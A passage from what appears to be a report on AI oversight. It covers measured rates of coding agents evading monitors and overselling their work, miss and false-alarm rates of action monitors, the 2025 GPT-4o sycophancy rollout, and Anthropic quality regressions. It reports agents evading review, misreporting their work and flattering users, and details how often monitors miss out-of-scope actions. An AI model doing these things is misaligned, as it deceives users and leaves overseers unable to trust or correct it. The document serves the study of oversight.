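| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into production. The rates of 1.9% and 1.8% apply only to the roughly 5,000 public sessions. Across all 8,600 sessions, both would be about 1.1%. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules. A session with no review process can't contain evasion, so the evasion rate depends partly on how many developers set up reviews.

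Transluce used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Transluce tested the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge called severe, compared verdicts with a small set of human labels, and rewrote the rubrics where they failed. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether it should stand. Like auto mode's second stage, this review can remove false alarms but can't recover cases that the judge missed.

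These precautions are sensible, but Transluce does not publish how often the judge agrees with people. A hundred random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour, too few to estimate a miss rate. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would account for about half of the reported 1.9%, so correcting for judge error could change the result a good deal. The judge probably misses some cases too, because Transluce found that lies by omission were hard to detect and labelled a case severe only when the transcript itself proved it.

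### Comparing the published figures

| Monitor | Unit | Sample | Source of truth | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Action | 52 overeager and 10,000 ordinary actions | Employees' refusals and later flags for the 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Planted command | 1,053 | Commands chosen as dangerous | 11% | Not reported |
| Paid testers, August 2026 | Planted command | The same 1,053 | Commands chosen as dangerous | 86% | Not reported |
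| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues | Action | 253 actions from ambiguous requests | Benchmark's reference answers | 81% | 32% of authorised actions that the classifier judged |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | Action | 24 out-of-scope and 52 authorised | Benchmark's reference answers | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | Action | 84 out-of-scope and 116 authorised | Benchmark's reference answers | 93% | 10% |
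| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | Action | 35 out-of-scope and 49 authorised | Benchmark's reference answers | 80% | 31% |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Conversation | Tens of millions of trajectories | Employee reports, for a few cases | Unknown | Unknown |
| Transluce's judge | Session | About 5,000 public sessions | Spot checks and a small human-labelled set | Not reported | Not reported |

Only the two August rows measure different reviewers on the same items. The figures for Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

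Auto mode's false-alarm rate ranges from 0.4% on employees' work to over 30% on ambiguous requests. The Fable 5 classifiers also interrupted specialists far more often than ordinary users. A company that buys a monitor therefore can't assume that the vendor's error rates will apply to its own traffic, even if the vendor measured them carefully.

### Changes that got past the checks

Checks can also miss a change in a whole model or product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

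Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the evaluation and A/B test results.

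The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. If users tend to rate flattery highly, a model that flatters them would score well in both training and testing.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let some users try some updates early and give feedback.

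The faults that prompted MarginLab's tracker occurred in August and September 2025 in the systems that run Anthropic's models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. A server misconfiguration corrupted some outputs, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints hard to connect.

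Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting. Willison's blog post about the faults, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Small samples could also hide such a fault. If a model normally passes 60% of 500 test tasks, and a fault halves its success rate on 16% of requests, the pass rate would fall by 4.8 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between two such runs is about 6 points.

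Anthropic identified the problems only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problems as resolved on 17 September. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous monitoring and better tools for investigating complaints.

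The promised improvements didn't prevent a similar failure the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes made in March and April 2026. One reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default. Another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. That change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

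The third change told the agent to write less. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. More of its staff will use the same version as customers, and changes that could reduce quality will reach users gradually.

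Anthropic says users revealed the faults by sending specific, reproducible examples, although it had trouble at first telling their reports from the normal variation in feedback. The refund company could chart complaints per 1,000 sessions for each version of its agent and investigate any unusual rise, even if every automated test still passed. It could also ask some customers in advance for permission to read their sessions, so that its engineers would have some to read during an investigation.
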